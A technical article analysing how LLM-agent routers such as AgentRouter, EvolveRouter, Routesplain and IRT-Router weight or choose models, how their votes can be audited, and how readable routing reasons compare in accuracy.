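| gpt-oss-20b, ReAct with reflection | The Devil's Hairpin | 1 | 0.1209 | 2.90 |
| Mixtral, self-consistency | The Fatal Mistake | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.24 |
| Mixtral, chain-of-thought | The Devil's Hairpin | 1 | 0.0098 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3-8B, debate | The Fatal Mistake | 0 | 0.0096 | 0.23 |
| Mixtral, debate | The Fatal Mistake | 0 | 0.0087 | 0.21 |

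The four gpt-oss-20b agents together have 0.49 of the weight, and their weights differ by only about 3%. Across all agents, the highest weight is 14 times the lowest. Mixtral with chain-of-thought answered correctly but had a weight of only 0.0098, slightly less than Mixtral with self-consistency, which answered wrongly. This is not necessarily a mistake by the router, because the question offers only two films and a guess is right half the time.

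### Backbones and strategies

The published weights contain some direct comparisons. In some cases, two agents use the same strategy on different backbones. In others, several agents share a backbone and differ in strategy. The table gives the larger weight divided by the smaller:

| Question | Same strategy, different backbones | Same backbone, different strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | 1.04 (raw, Qwen and gpt-oss), 13.8 (raw, gpt-oss and Mixtral), 14.3 (raw, Qwen and Mixtral), 15.7 (debate, gpt-oss and Mixtral) | at most 1.01 (gpt-oss), 1.28 (Mixtral) |
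| Accident | 14.4 (raw, Qwen and Mixtral), 19.7 (debate, Qwen and Mixtral) | at most 1.13 (Qwen), 1.49 (Mixtral) |
| Film | 1.11 (debate, Llama and Mixtral), 12.6 (self-consistency, gpt-oss and Mixtral), 12.8 (chain-of-thought, gpt-oss and Mixtral) | at most 1.03 (gpt-oss), 1.14 (Mixtral) |

With the same strategy, a gpt-oss-20b or Qwen agent has 13 to 20 times the weight of a Mixtral agent. Other changes of backbone matter much less. The raw Qwen and gpt-oss-20b agents have almost equal weights on the singer question, as do the Llama and Mixtral debate agents on the film question. Changing the strategy but not the backbone always changes the weight by less than a factor of 1.5. Choosing the agents with the highest and lowest weights exaggerates the gap between Mixtral and the leading backbones. But if backbones didn't matter, all four agents in a group would share one only 0.6% of the time,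 and they do in four of the six groups.

The order of the strategies also looks close to arbitrary. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b with multi-agent summary had the highest F1 of any agent on 2Wiki, but it is not among the top four for the film question. Chain-of-thought ranks first for that question, although it had the second-lowest F1 of the six gpt-oss-20b strategies.

### Flatter than the target, steeper than the averages

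In the soft target, a right agent gets about 55 times the share of an agent with no correct words. The router's highest weight is only 16 times its lowest on the singer question, 22 times on the accident question and 14 times on the film question. Suppose that only the six gpt-oss-20b agents and the one Mixtral agent got the film question right. Each right agent would then have a target of 0.137 and each wrong one 0.0025. The wrong agents in the table have weights of 0.0087 to 0.0099, about 3.5 to 4 times their target. A router that can't predict with certainty which agents will fail has to give the likely failures more weight than the target does.

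The weights are nevertheless much steeper than average accuracy would suggest. In the later measurements by Huang and colleagues, the six Qwen agents had an average EM of 41 on NewsQA and the six Mixtral agents 28. If about as many other agents are right each time, and partial credit is ignored, the ratio of their average soft targets is roughly

(0.41 × 54.6 + 0.59) / (0.28 × 54.6 + 0.72) ≈ 1.4

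On the accident question, the router gave Qwen agents 14 to 20 times the weight of Mixtral agents with the same strategy. The same calculation for gpt-oss-20b and Mixtral on 2Wiki gives a ratio of 1.5, compared with about 13 on the film question.

A router that had learned only averages would not produce such steep weights. This one may have recognised questions on which Mixtral tends to fail, or it may be overconfident, as neural networks trained on only 500 examples often are. Zhang and colleagues may also have picked questions on which the weights looked especially clear.

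The two NewsQA questions provide some evidence that the router adjusts its weights to the individual question. Qwen with chain-of-thought has a weight of 0.081 on the accident question but is outside the top four on the singer question, so its weight there is at most 0.0597. Mixtral's weights are almost the same on both questions. This pattern would fit a router that gives Mixtral a fixed low weight on NewsQA and shifts the rest between Qwen and gpt-oss-20b.

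### What eight weights can prove about a vote

The eight published weights are enough to prove the result of the film vote. The four gpt-oss-20b agents hold 0.4930 of the weight and the Mixtral agent that agreed with them holds 0.0098, for a total of 0.5028. No other answer can get more than 0.4972, whatever the other 16 agents answered. The Mixtral agent's vote is necessary for this proof because the four gpt-oss-20b agents alone hold slightly less than half.

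The weights in the table are not enough to determine the other two votes. The four listed agents that support the winning answer have a combined weight of 0.24 on the singer question and 0.31 on the accident question. In both cases, a rival answer could have won with the support of five of the 16 unlisted agents, but no fewer, because no unlisted agent can outweigh the fourth agent in the table.

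The accident question is particularly at risk of splitting weight among answers that have the same meaning but different wording. Any agents that answered "Lost control on curve" would have formed a separate group. If several such groups each took some weight, an answer with another meaning could have won even though most of the weight supported one explanation. The shared prompt also requires a best guess, but if several agents ignore this rule and answer "unknown", their weights add up like those of any other answer.

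AgentRouter answers all three published questions correctly, and in each case the four agents with the highest weights agree. Its EM was 48.7 on NewsQA and 67.3 on 2Wiki, so it would get two random NewsQA questions and one random 2Wiki question all right only 16% of the time. Failures would be more informative, especially those in which agents with the right answer lost to agents with a wrong answer and higher weights. Zhang and colleagues sort the errors of individual agents into wrong content, wrong format, partly right answers mixed with other material, and missing answers, but they give no example of an error by the router.

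### What an audit needs to record

A full audit needs the weights and answers of all 24 agents on every test question. A developer should save these when the system runs, because running it again may give different answers. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, propose a standard for records that let a reviewer inspect what an AI answer rests on. They cite an experiment in which a model received the same prompt 1,000 times at a sampling temperature of 0 and produced 80 different outputs. For each question, the record should include:

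- the question, its passages, its type and, where one exists, the reference answer;
- the versions of the router, the backbones and the prompts;
- all 24 weights, including those of agents that the system didn't call;
- the exact prompt that each backbone received;
- each agent's answer as written and after normalisation;
- intermediate text, such as the debaters' quotations from the passages;
- the final answer and the rule that produced it.

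The exact prompt matters because selected text can be cut before it reaches the model. In an experiment by Ozturk and Aydiner, this happened in 118 of the 221 cases where the system had selected text containing the answer. The record should also distinguish a failed call from an empty answer. Their standard requires a missing measurement to be marked as missing, with a reason, and never as a zero. Otherwise, an agent whose server timed out would look like one that couldn't answer.

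EvolveRouter already stores much of this. Huang and colleagues cache every agent's answers under keys that include a fingerprint of the prompt, so an answer to an old prompt isn't mistaken for an answer to a new one. They also archive examples with reference answers and router weights, but only for failures. An audit also needs successes to test whether higher weights go with better answers.

### Recomputing the vote and its margin

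The first check is to add up the recorded weights for each answer and confirm that the result matches the system's answer. The *margin* is the winner's total minus the runner-up's:

M(q) = W₁(q) − W₂(q)

Suppose that a pool has five agents on three backbones, P, Q and R, and that they answer a question as follows:

| Agent | Answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| P, raw | A | 0.30 |
| P, debate | A | 0.22 |
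| Q, raw | B | 0.20 |
| Q, debate | B | 0.16 |
| R, raw | B | 0.12 |

Answer A has 0.30 + 0.22 = 0.52 and B has 0.20 + 0.16 + 0.12 = 0.48, so A wins by 0.04. An unweighted vote would have chosen B by three votes to two, so the weights changed the result. Moving slightly more than 0.02 of the weight from A's supporters to B's would make B win, because the move lowers A's total and raises B's by the same amount.

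EvolveRouter's stopping rule uses only the leading answer's share, which is 0.52 here, so it doesn't account for the margin. If three other answers had 0.16 each, the share would still be 0.52, but the margin would be 0.36.

Differences in wording can make the margin misleading. If the debate agent on Q had worded answer B differently, B's votes would split into 0.32 and 0.16, and the margin would rise from 0.04 to 0.20. An auditor should therefore compute the vote twice, once comparing strings as the system does and once after grouping answers with the same meaning. Before taking their unweighted majority vote, Huang and colleagues convert the answers to a standard form, which merges answers that differ only in spelling or punctuation but doesn't group them by meaning.

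### Removing an agent or a backbone

The next check is to leave out one agent at a time and see whether the answer changes. When one of the winner's supporters drops out, the runner-up overtakes the winner if the agent's weight is larger than the margin. In the example, this is true of both P agents:

| Removed | Total for A | Total for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.52 | 0.48 | A |
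| P, raw | 0.22 | 0.48 | B |
| P, debate | 0.30 | 0.48 | B |
| Q, raw | 0.52 | 0.28 | A |
| Both P agents | 0 | 0.48 | B |
| Both Q agents | 0.52 | 0.12 | A |

There is no need to rescale the remaining weights, because dividing them all by the same number can't change the winner.

Removing a whole backbone is the more informative test for AgentRouter's pool, since agents on the same backbone tend to make the same mistakes. In the film vote, removing gpt-oss-20b would leave one published vote for the right answer, with a weight of 0.0098, and three for the wrong answer, *The Fatal Mistake*, with a total weight of 0.0281. The 14 unlisted agents on other backbones would then decide the result. If they also favoured *The Fatal Mistake*, the system was right only because of gpt-oss-20b.

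Across a dataset, a developer can count how often removing an agent turns a wrong answer into a right one and how often it does the reverse. If removal corrects 12 answers and makes 5 wrong, the agent probably has too much weight, although a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 14% of the time.

These calculations show what the agent's vote contributed, but not what the router would do without the agent. In AgentRouter, the agent is also a node in the graph and sends messages to the entities, so deleting it would change the scores of the remaining agents. To measure that change, the developer has to run the network again on the smaller graph.

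EvolveRouter is harder to audit because it stops calling agents early. On 2Wiki, it calls 2.9 agents on average, so the record contains 24 weights but only about three answers. If an auditor removed one of the first two agents, the system would call another agent whose answer nobody recorded. The developer can record the missing answers for a random sample of questions by running all 24 agents on them.

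### Whether higher weight goes with higher accuracy

Sorting all agents on all questions by weight to see whether those with higher weights were right more often can be misleading. On an easy question that every agent gets right, the weights should all be close to 0.042, while on a hard question an agent may have a weight of 0.12 and still be wrong. Pooling the two questions would make lower weights appear to go with higher accuracy, even if the router ordered the agents well on each question.

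The comparison should therefore stay within each question, as concordance does. Concordance is the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong agent, in which the right agent has the higher score. It is 14/15 for the eight published agents on the film question. But a high value was almost inevitable because those agents were chosen from the extremes, and any router that favoured gpt-oss-20b would score well.

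A stricter version counts only pairs that share a backbone, to test whether the router can tell good strategies from bad ones. The eight agents contain two such pairs. Mixtral with chain-of-thought, which was right, had a higher weight than Mixtral with debate but a lower weight than Mixtral with self-consistency, both of which were wrong. The router therefore ordered one of the two pairs correctly, as expected by chance. Over a large test set, a value near 0.5 would mean that the router chooses only among backbones, in which case a pool of four agents might do almost as well as one of 24.

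The margin needs a similar check, which the developer can do by grouping the test questions by margin and measuring each group's accuracy. If wider margins go with higher accuracy, a narrow margin can serve as a warning. Shared mistakes would weaken this link, because six agents on a strong backbone can give the same wrong answer and produce a wide margin.

### Replacing the weights

None of these checks shows whether the weights suit the particular question. To test that, the developer can replace the weights and recompute the votes from the stored answers. The simplest replacement is each agent's average weight over the dataset. Suppose the averages for the five agents in the example are 0.24, 0.20, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.16. Answer A then gets 0.44 and B gets 0.56, so B wins. The question's own weights chose A, so they gain one correct answer over the averages if A is right and lose one if B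 is right.

Average weights are flatter than the weights for single questions, so flatness alone could cause a difference in accuracy. A second replacement avoids this problem by shuffling whole sets of weights among the questions, which keeps each set just as steep but gives it to another question. The developer can repeat the shuffle 1,000 times and count how often the shuffled weights score at least as well as the original ones. If that happens fewer than 50 times, chance is an unlikely explanation for the router's advantage.

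Each comparison tests a different kind of knowledge:

| The question's own weights beat | What the router has probably learned |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | Which agents are strong on this dataset |
| The dataset's average weights | When to depart from those averages |
| Weights from a random question | Which weights suit which questions |
| Weights from a random question of the same type | Something beyond the type of question |

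The published cases aren't enough to run this test. With the film question's weights, the answer to the accident question would depend mainly on the gpt-oss-20b agents, whose answers are missing from the published list. The test should also swap weights only between questions from the same dataset, because a swap across datasets would mostly measure the difference between the datasets.

Testing replacement weights requires no model calls beyond those for the original answers, but it requires many questions. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 questions, and exactly one of the two sets of weights gives the right answer on 60 of them. The original weights would have to be right on at least 39 of those 60, a gain of 1.8 percentage points, to pass the usual 5% significance threshold. With AgentRouter's existing 100 test questions, a developer could detect only a much larger effect.

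### What a weight can't show

The weights add up to 1 even if every agent is wrong, so a wide margin doesn't mean that an answer is probably right. Recording the scores that the network computes before the softmax wouldn't help, because adding 10 to all 24 scores leaves every weight unchanged. Training therefore never teaches the router whether the scores should be high or low overall. Route-to-Reason's separate predictions of success do estimate how likely an answer is to be right.

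A weight also doesn't explain an answer. Ozturk and Aydiner make this point about their own router, which distributes weight over 15 modules for different subject areas, all attached to one Qwen3-8B model. The module with the largest weight matched the subject of the input in 137 of 150 tests, but they warn that the weights describe only how the router allocates attention across modules. The weights don't measure what a module contributed to the facts in an answer or prove that the answer depended on it.

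AgentRouter is easier to check in one respect, because a vote is a sum that anyone with the record can repeat, whereas modules inside a model combine their effects in ways that can't be read from the weights. Removing an agent therefore shows whether its vote changed the result, but not why the router gave the agent a high weight or how the agent reached its answer. The gpt-oss-20b agents may have found the directors' dates in the passages, remembered them from training or guessed.

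To find out, the developer has to change something and run the agents again. Ozturk and Aydiner altered a value in a source document, and the answer changed to match in all five cases they tried, but five is a small sample and they did not complete their test plan. For the film question, a developer could swap the two directors' dates of death in the passages. Agents that read the passages should then change their answer to *The Fatal Mistake*, while agents that rely on memory should not. An agent that guesses might do either, so the developer would need to repeat the test on many questions.

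## Routers designed to explain their choices

AgentRouter's weights show how much the router relied on each agent for a question, but not why, because the scores come from embeddings whose individual numbers don't correspond to named properties. Three other routers each pick one model per question, using quantities that a person can interpret. Routesplain uses named properties of the question, IRT-Router uses estimates of question difficulty and model ability, and a third router counts patterns in the text, such as digits and brackets.

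### Routing on named concepts

Štorek, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Routesplain*, built a router for questions about software tasks, such as writing code, repairing it or predicting what a program returns. They collected 38,685 questions and ran 16 models from OpenAI, xAI and Meta on all of them.

The router consists of two small neural networks. The first turns the question's embedding into *concepts*: the type of task, the domain, the code libraries, the programming language, the natural language and three measures of complexity. The second network receives only these concepts and scores each of the 16 models. The router calls the model with the highest score.

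An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what determined the choice. Routesplain's concepts are faithful because the second network receives only the concept values, not the question, so two questions with identical values always go to the same model. A language model that explains a router's choice afterwards can give a plausible reason that played no part in it.

Concept values can still carry hidden information, a problem called leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) explains that a predicted value can encode more than the probability that the concept is present. If developers train both networks together, the first can learn to pass the second useful signals that the concept's name doesn't describe. Štorek and colleagues train the networks separately, so the second learns from the true concept labels and can't learn to use such signals. According to *Leakage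 and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), separate training rules out leakage if the concepts are also strictly yes or no. Routesplain's complexity measures are graded, so this guarantee doesn't fully cover them.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests directly for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training examples and retraining. Without leakage, an image classifier should then perform at chance, while a router should fall to the accuracy of the best single model, because it could still learn to call that model every time.

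### Correcting a concept

A user who sees that the router has mistaken a PHP question for a Rust question can change that one concept and get a new choice without retraining the router. To test whether choices respond sensibly to such changes, Štorek and colleagues made 1,000 artificial lists of concepts for each of five pairs of programming languages, then changed only the language. The combined selection probability of the three best models for the new language rose by 37 percentage points on average. Switching to PHP moved choices towards Llama models, and switching to Rust moved them towards OpenAI's reasoning models.

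The same kind of intervention can locate the router's weaknesses. On the test questions, the team replaced one group of predicted concepts at a time with the true labels. In a separate test, they removed each group and retrained the router. Accuracy in %, with cost ignored:

| Concept group | With true labels | Without the group |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.27 | 62.27 |
| Task type | 62.30 | 62.27 |
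| Domain | 62.27 | 62.19 |
| Libraries | 62.26 | 61.69 |
| Natural language | 62.26 | 62.11 |
| Programming language | 62.27 | 60.43 |
| Complexity | 66.32 | 61.45 |

Complexity prediction is the main weakness. Replacing the predicted complexity labels with the true ones adds 4.05 points, while doing the same for any other group adds at most 0.03. The first network often gets the libraries wrong, but correcting them doesn't help.

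However, the definition of complexity makes the 4.05 points look more attainable than they are. A question's complexity is the share of models that failed on it, which the team calculated for all models, for reasoning models and for the other models. The true labels therefore partly reveal which models answered correctly. If they show that every ordinary model failed and every reasoning model succeeded, the router only has to pick a reasoning model. These values are known only after all 16 models have answered, when a router is no longer needed.

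The predicted complexity was off by 0.176 on average, or about three models out of 16. The team also tried standard measures of program complexity, such as the number of lines, but they didn't help. Users can easily correct the programming language, but they can only guess the complexity, which is the concept that matters most and the hardest to correct by hand.

The share of models that failed a question also doesn't show which models failed. In *RIDE* (2025), 37% of models correctly answered each of two mathematics questions. Four strong models solved the first but failed the second, so a method that accounts for model ability rated the second as harder (0.778 against 0.599).

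### Scoring difficulty and ability

That method is *item response theory*, the family of test models to which the Rasch model belongs. Song, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *IRT-Router*, treat 20 language models as test-takers and questions as test items. The predicted chance that model M answers question q correctly is

P(q, M) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a_q · θ_M − b_q)))

Here θ_M is a list of 25 numbers for the model's abilities, a_q is a list of 25 numbers for how much each ability matters on this question, and b_q is the question's difficulty. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. With a single ability and a_q = 1, the formula becomes the Rasch model. The router calculates a_q and b_q from the question's embedding and θ_M from the embedding of a short written profile of the model. It then picks the model with the highest

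score = α · P − β · C

where C is the model's output price as a fraction of the highest price in the pool, and α and β add up to 1.

An auditor can see from the formula when difficulty matters. The router subtracts the same b_q for every model, so difficulty can't change which model has the best chance of answering correctly. It can affect the choice only because the router also weighs price. If a strong model and a cheap one have prices C of 0.40 and 0.02, and α = 0.8, the strong model must raise the chance of a right answer by at least 0.2 × 0.38 / 0.8 = 9.5 percentage points to be chosen. As under the Rasch model, its gain is largest on moderately difficult questions, so the router may choose the cheap model for both the easiest and the hardest ones.

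In the experiment, the router sent 80% of the hardest 30% of questions to DeepSeek-Chat and 99% of the easiest 30% to a cheaper, compressed Qwen2.5-32B.

The difficulty scores are less informative than they seem. Song and colleagues publish two competition problems, one from level 2 with a difficulty of −0.117 and one from level 4 with a difficulty of −0.047. The level 4 problem correctly scores higher, but the 0.07 difference changes the predicted chance of a correct answer by less than two percentage points.

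The 25 abilities are even harder to interpret. Multiplying every number in a_q and θ_M by −1 leaves all predictions unchanged, but the strongest model may then appear to have the lowest abilities. Many other transformations also leave the predictions unchanged, so training can produce any of these solutions. *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) retrained a similar router model and compared its ability scores between runs. The average correlation for each ability was 0.00, rising to between 0.10 and 0.43 after the scores were rotated into the best alignment. When each ability was tied to a named skill and questions could depend only on their own skills, the correlation rose to 0.96.

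Song and colleagues also offer a version with 25 named abilities, such as "mathematical calculation" and "cultural understanding". GPT-4o mini decides which abilities each group of similar questions needs. The scores may not measure these abilities well. DeepSeek-Chat, one of the strongest models in the pool, scored below the much smaller Ministral-8B on "ethical and moral consideration", possibly because few training questions tested it. Arda and colleagues constrain their network so that a higher skill can never lower the predicted chance of success. IRT-Router's published formulas don't include this constraint.

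With α = 0.8, IRT-Router's basic version scored 80.7% on its test questions, compared with 77.5% for GPT-4o, at about a thirtieth of the cost. DeepSeek-Chat, one of the cheapest models, averaged 81% on its own on the training questions, which came from the same datasets. Always calling DeepSeek-Chat would probably have matched the router's accuracy. The router also picked the best model after accounting for cost on only 2.7% of questions, while a random pick among 20 models would succeed 5% of the time. Song and colleagues attribute this partly to near-ties between models.

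### Counting patterns in the text

*Routing Without Embeddings* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the text encoder with 128 regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. One pattern matches any digit, so the question "Add 17 and 8." gets a count of 3. Others match capitalised words, LaTeX commands, Cyrillic letters or the keywords of a programming language.

To find the patterns, the team started from the internal activity of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, on about 20,000 public documents. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits such activity into more interpretable parts, produced 16,384 features with short descriptions. The team grouped features that tended to rise and fall together into 128 families. For each family, Claude Opus 5 wrote three patterns, saw how well their counts tracked the family's activity, and wrote three more, and the team kept the best of the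 six. A router using patterns that Claude wrote without this guidance reached 75.67% accuracy, compared with 76.43% for the full method.

Averaged over four routing benchmarks, the best neural encoder, Llama-3.1-8B, reached 76.41%, and the best single model reached 73.50%. The pattern router beat every encoder on Nine-by-30k and was slightly behind the best encoder on each of the other three benchmarks.

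Routing with the patterns took a median of 2.2 milliseconds on a CPU, compared with 19.5 for the encoder Qwen2.5-0.5B on a GPU. But on a mixture of questions from all four benchmarks, the slowest 1% took at least 33.6 milliseconds with the patterns and 22.6 with Qwen. Both delays are short compared with the time a language model takes to write an answer.

Because the patterns depend on the surface of the text, rewording could be a problem. The team had a language model rewrite each test question in four ways (accuracy in %):

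| Test questions | 128 patterns | Qwen2.5-0.5B | MPNet (sentence encoder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.43 | 76.33 | 74.96 |
| Misspelled | 76.43 | 75.80 | 74.81 |
| Synonyms | 75.74 | 75.28 | 74.69 |
| Restructured sentences | 75.41 | 75.71 | 74.92 |
| Paraphrased | 74.92 | 75.18 | 74.63 |

The pattern router has the highest average over the four rewrites because of its scores on misspellings and synonyms, but it falls behind Qwen when the sentences change. MPNet's score drops the least but starts lower. The table doesn't show how often the router switched models, which can happen without changing average accuracy.

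The patterns are readable, but the decision is harder to follow. A forest of 100 or 300 decision trees, too many to trace by hand, turns the counts into a score for each model. The list also includes the same pattern for digits three times and the same pattern for capitalised words five times, so one property's influence can be spread over several entries.

### What an auditor can check

All three designs let an auditor examine the reason for a choice, which AgentRouter's graph network does not:

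| Router | What an auditor can read | What an auditor can test without calling a language model | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routesplain | The concepts of the question | Whether they are correct, and how the choice changes after a correction | How the second network combines them |
| IRT-Router | Difficulty, abilities, predicted chance and price | Which part of the formula decided the choice | What the unnamed abilities mean |
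| Pattern router | The count for each pattern | Which words or symbols matched, and how the choice changes when they do | How hundreds of trees combine the counts |
| AgentRouter | 24 weights and, with a saved record, 24 answers | Whether the weights changed the result of the vote | Why an agent received its weight |

AgentRouter's outcomes are easier to check, because an auditor can recount its vote from the stored answers. With the three readable routers, an auditor has to run another model to find out whether it would have done better.

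### What readability costs

Štorek and colleagues conclude that routing on concepts doesn't sacrifice performance. Their own results and those of Lu and colleagues, who compared 21 routers, only partly support such a claim (accuracy in %):

| Readable router | Accuracy | Less readable alternative | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routesplain, cost ignored | 62.3 | Small neural network, same embeddings | 63.5 | −1.2 |
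| IRT-Router, better of two versions | 73.6 | Small neural network | 76.5 | −2.9 |
| 128 patterns, forest | 76.4 | Llama-3.1-8B embeddings, forest | 76.4 | 0.0 |
| 128 patterns, one tree | 75.2 | Llama-3.1-8B embeddings, forest | 76.4 | −1.2 |

Štorek and colleagues compared Routesplain with the neural network at 20 settings, each giving cost a different importance. The neural network was ahead at 13, including the eight that gave cost the least importance. Routesplain was ahead at six, and they tied at one. Most of the differences were small, so it is fair to call Routesplain nearly as accurate.

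The pattern router loses nothing only when it uses a forest. A single tree, which a person can follow from the counts to the chosen model, loses 1.3 of the 2.9 points that the forest gains over the best single model. Arda and colleagues found a similar loss when they tied abilities to named skills, which lowered the share of correct predictions on unseen questions from 69.4% to 67.6%.

### A readable reason can be a bad one

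A faithful explanation shows what a router relied on, but not whether relying on it was wise. *Explainable Model Routing for Agentic Workflows* (Okamoto, Erol and Riedl, 2026) describes Topaz, a router for multi-step tasks that matches the skills a task needs with each model's skills and weighs the match against cost. A language model then turns the logged numbers into a written explanation. In a customer-support example with a high sensitivity to cost, Topaz sent the refund calculation to Mistral Small 3.1, which had a mathematics score of 0.506, compared with 0.999 for Gemini 3 Pro. The explanation accurately stated that the system had traded mathematical ability for savings, but a customer could still get the wrong refund. Okamoto and colleagues note that Topaz explains which model it selected and why, not how that model's output turns out.

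The evidence behind a router's stated reason can also be faulty. In the Routesplain data, Grok 3 mini scored 52 points higher on Java than the larger Grok 3. A gap that large in favor of the smaller model may come from the format of the answers rather than from skill. If so, "this is a Java question" would accurately explain why the router chose Grok 3 mini, but it would be a poor reason for the choice.

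Readable reasons make such errors easier to find. A developer can collect every question that the router sent to a particular model because it involved Java, run the best single model on the same questions, and score both sets of answers against the reference answers. AgentRouter's weights have no named reasons attached, so a developer can't use them to group questions by reason.

### Labels for strategies

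All three systems route among models. To make them choose a strategy too, a developer would need to record whether each pair of model and strategy answered each training question correctly. AgentRouter's training produces such labels, but only 12,000 per dataset (500 questions for each of 24 agents). IRT-Router trained on 488,600 labels and Routesplain on about 495,000. Running AgentRouter's pool on IRT-Router's 24,430 training questions would take over a million model calls. Strategies on the same backbone often differ by only a few points, so the developer would also need several answers to each question to tell real differences from chance.

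The pattern router would need nothing else, because its patterns stay the same and only the forest has to learn the new scores. Routesplain would also need concepts that distinguish strategies, such as how many passages a question requires or whether it involves a calculation, and complexity measures that show which strategies failed as well as which models.

In item response theory, each pair of a model and a reasoning strategy can be a separate test-taker. IRT-Router lists GPT-4o mini with and without chain-of-thought as two candidates, and *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) treats every combination of a model and a test condition as a test-taker. With only one ability per test-taker, however, the same pair would have the best chance on every question, so the router would change strategy only to save money. The router needs several abilities per test-taker to learn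 that debate suits some questions and a direct answer suits others.

The developer would also have to record the cost of each strategy. IRT-Router gives both versions of GPT-4o mini the same price per token, although chain-of-thought usually uses more tokens. By that measure, a debate with three calls would cost no more than a single answer.
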